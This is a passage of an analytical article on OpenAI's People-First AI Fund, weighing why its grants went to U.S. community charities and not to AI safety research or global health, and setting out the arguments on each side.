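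A wish for publicity doesn't fully explain the choice of causes, either. OpenAI's company also announced its support for alignment research through The Alignment Project, and could expect some credit for it. Publicity can explain why the fund left out safety only if we assume something further, such as that OpenAI thought voters and customers cared more about local charities.

OpenAI's decision to repeat the fund in 2026 fits a desire for publicity better than a plan to keep the attorneys general from objecting, since both had already agreed not to. But OpenAI still needed official goodwill, because the coalition was still asking Bonta to reopen the agreement and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The renewal would also make sense if the directors simply thought the first round had gone well.

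### A nonprofit with almost no grantmaking staff

The nonprofit may simply have had too few people to run a research program. OpenAI has not given this as a reason, but the nonprofit had one paid employee in 2024. OpenAI did not respond when The Chronicle asked in January 2026 what formal grantmaking infrastructure it had. Two months later, according to Fortune, the foundation was still planning to recruit an executive director to oversee its grants.

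Small charities are relatively easy to fund because a reviewer can read four short answers, check the applicant's tax status and send an unrestricted grant without supervising a project. A proposal to detect deception in AI models takes longer to judge, since the reviewer has to know whether the method is new, whether it could work on larger models, and how much computing power it needs. If staffing was the obstacle, safety grants should have been rare until the foundation hired specialists.

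The nonprofit's history does not fit that prediction. The nonprofit was just as small in 2024, when it paid for 14 grants to alignment researchers, presumably with help from the company's staff. OpenAI may have lost some of the people who had run the program when the Superalignment team broke up. But the company still employed safety researchers, and Zico Kolter, who researches AI safety, sat on the nonprofit's board.

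According to its lawyers, OpenAI also committed $50 million in research grants, money for computing and access to its models to a consortium with 15 research institutions in March 2025. This shows that the company could organize research funding on the same scale as the People-First AI Fund. It doesn't show that OpenAI had time to review alignment proposals, because the program was meant to speed up research and improve education with AI.

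Zingale's team brought in outside experts to help read the nearly 3,000 applications to the People-First AI Fund. OpenAI could have hired scientists in the same way to read a much smaller number of research proposals. Another grant to the AI Safety Fund, which the nonprofit had supported in 2024, would have been even quicker, because the directors would not have had to evaluate any laboratory themselves.

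The staff shortage probably helps explain the short application form and the lack of conditions on the grants. It is a weak explanation for the choice of civic and local causes, because funding some safety research would have been less work than running a national open call.

### What should the fund have supported?

A grant made for publicity can still keep a clinic open, so OpenAI's motives do not determine whether it made a good choice. That depends on how much good the grants do compared with other uses of the money, which even a sincere donor can misjudge.

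One argument for funding safety research is that it could benefit more people. A reliable way to detect deception in AI models could make people around the world safer, whereas a youth center mainly helps the young people who go there. Many other donors already support local causes such as libraries and orchestras. OpenAI also builds the systems that researchers worry about, so it arguably has a special duty to pay for independent study of them.

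The open call's budget could have made a large difference in a small field. It could have funded 42 laboratories at $950,000 each, the size of the nonprofit's largest university awards in 2024.

This might not have been better, because there may not have been 42 good proposals, research often fails, and OpenAI's money could create conflicts of interest. OpenAI's investors and customers also profit from its models, so arguably they should pay to make the models safe, leaving the charity to spend its money on other things.

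Supporters of community grants can point to needs that are more certain and immediate. In January 2025, Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation wanted OpenAI's charitable resources to help, above all, the people most at risk from inequality and AI. Their communities already face automated decisions about jobs and housing, and many of their charities were losing government money.

Fairness is another argument for funding these causes. OpenAI accepted tax-deductible donations and paid no tax on its assets while it was growing, so the public helped build its wealth. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, coalition members wanted that wealth to go to independent nonprofits "committed to serving the public interest". A legal aid office or a food bank would fit this description. But the petition also tied the money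 to OpenAI's original purposes, including safe AI, so both sides of the dispute can cite the coalition's campaign.

Some of the grants, such as the Pittsburgh orchestra's, weaken the case for funding communities because they had little to do with AI and almost any donor could have made them. The link to AI is stronger for groups that teach AI literacy or help workers whose jobs are changing.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely an AI disaster is and how much outside research could reduce the risk. Spending the whole fund on local services is hard to justify for someone who thinks even a few good studies could make such a disaster less likely, but people who doubt that a university's findings would change what AI companies release have good reason to prefer help that reaches people now.

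NickLaing, one of the critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, preferred global health. He was surprised that charities in poorer countries had received nothing, and mentioned efforts to help organizations such as Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, use AI for diagnosis. The critics there did not argue for safety research.

His objection is especially hard to answer for anyone who defends the fund as a way to share AI's benefits with all of humanity, because that aim gives people in poor countries one of the strongest claims, and the fund excluded them. The objection applies less to safety research, because work done in California could also protect people in Kenya.

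One defense is that the Commission started with communities its members knew, and that the foundation could help people elsewhere through other programs. There is some evidence of this. In August 2026 Makanju promised to use AI for people and communities "around the world", and the OpenAI Foundation has since announced a project on AI forecasting for smallholder farmers. But the second People-First AI Fund again funded only organizations in the United States.

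OpenAI's directors could also have funded more than one of these causes. Separate $50 million funds for American communities, safety research and health in poorer countries would have cost $150 million, or about 0.12 percent of the nonprofit's $130 billion stake.
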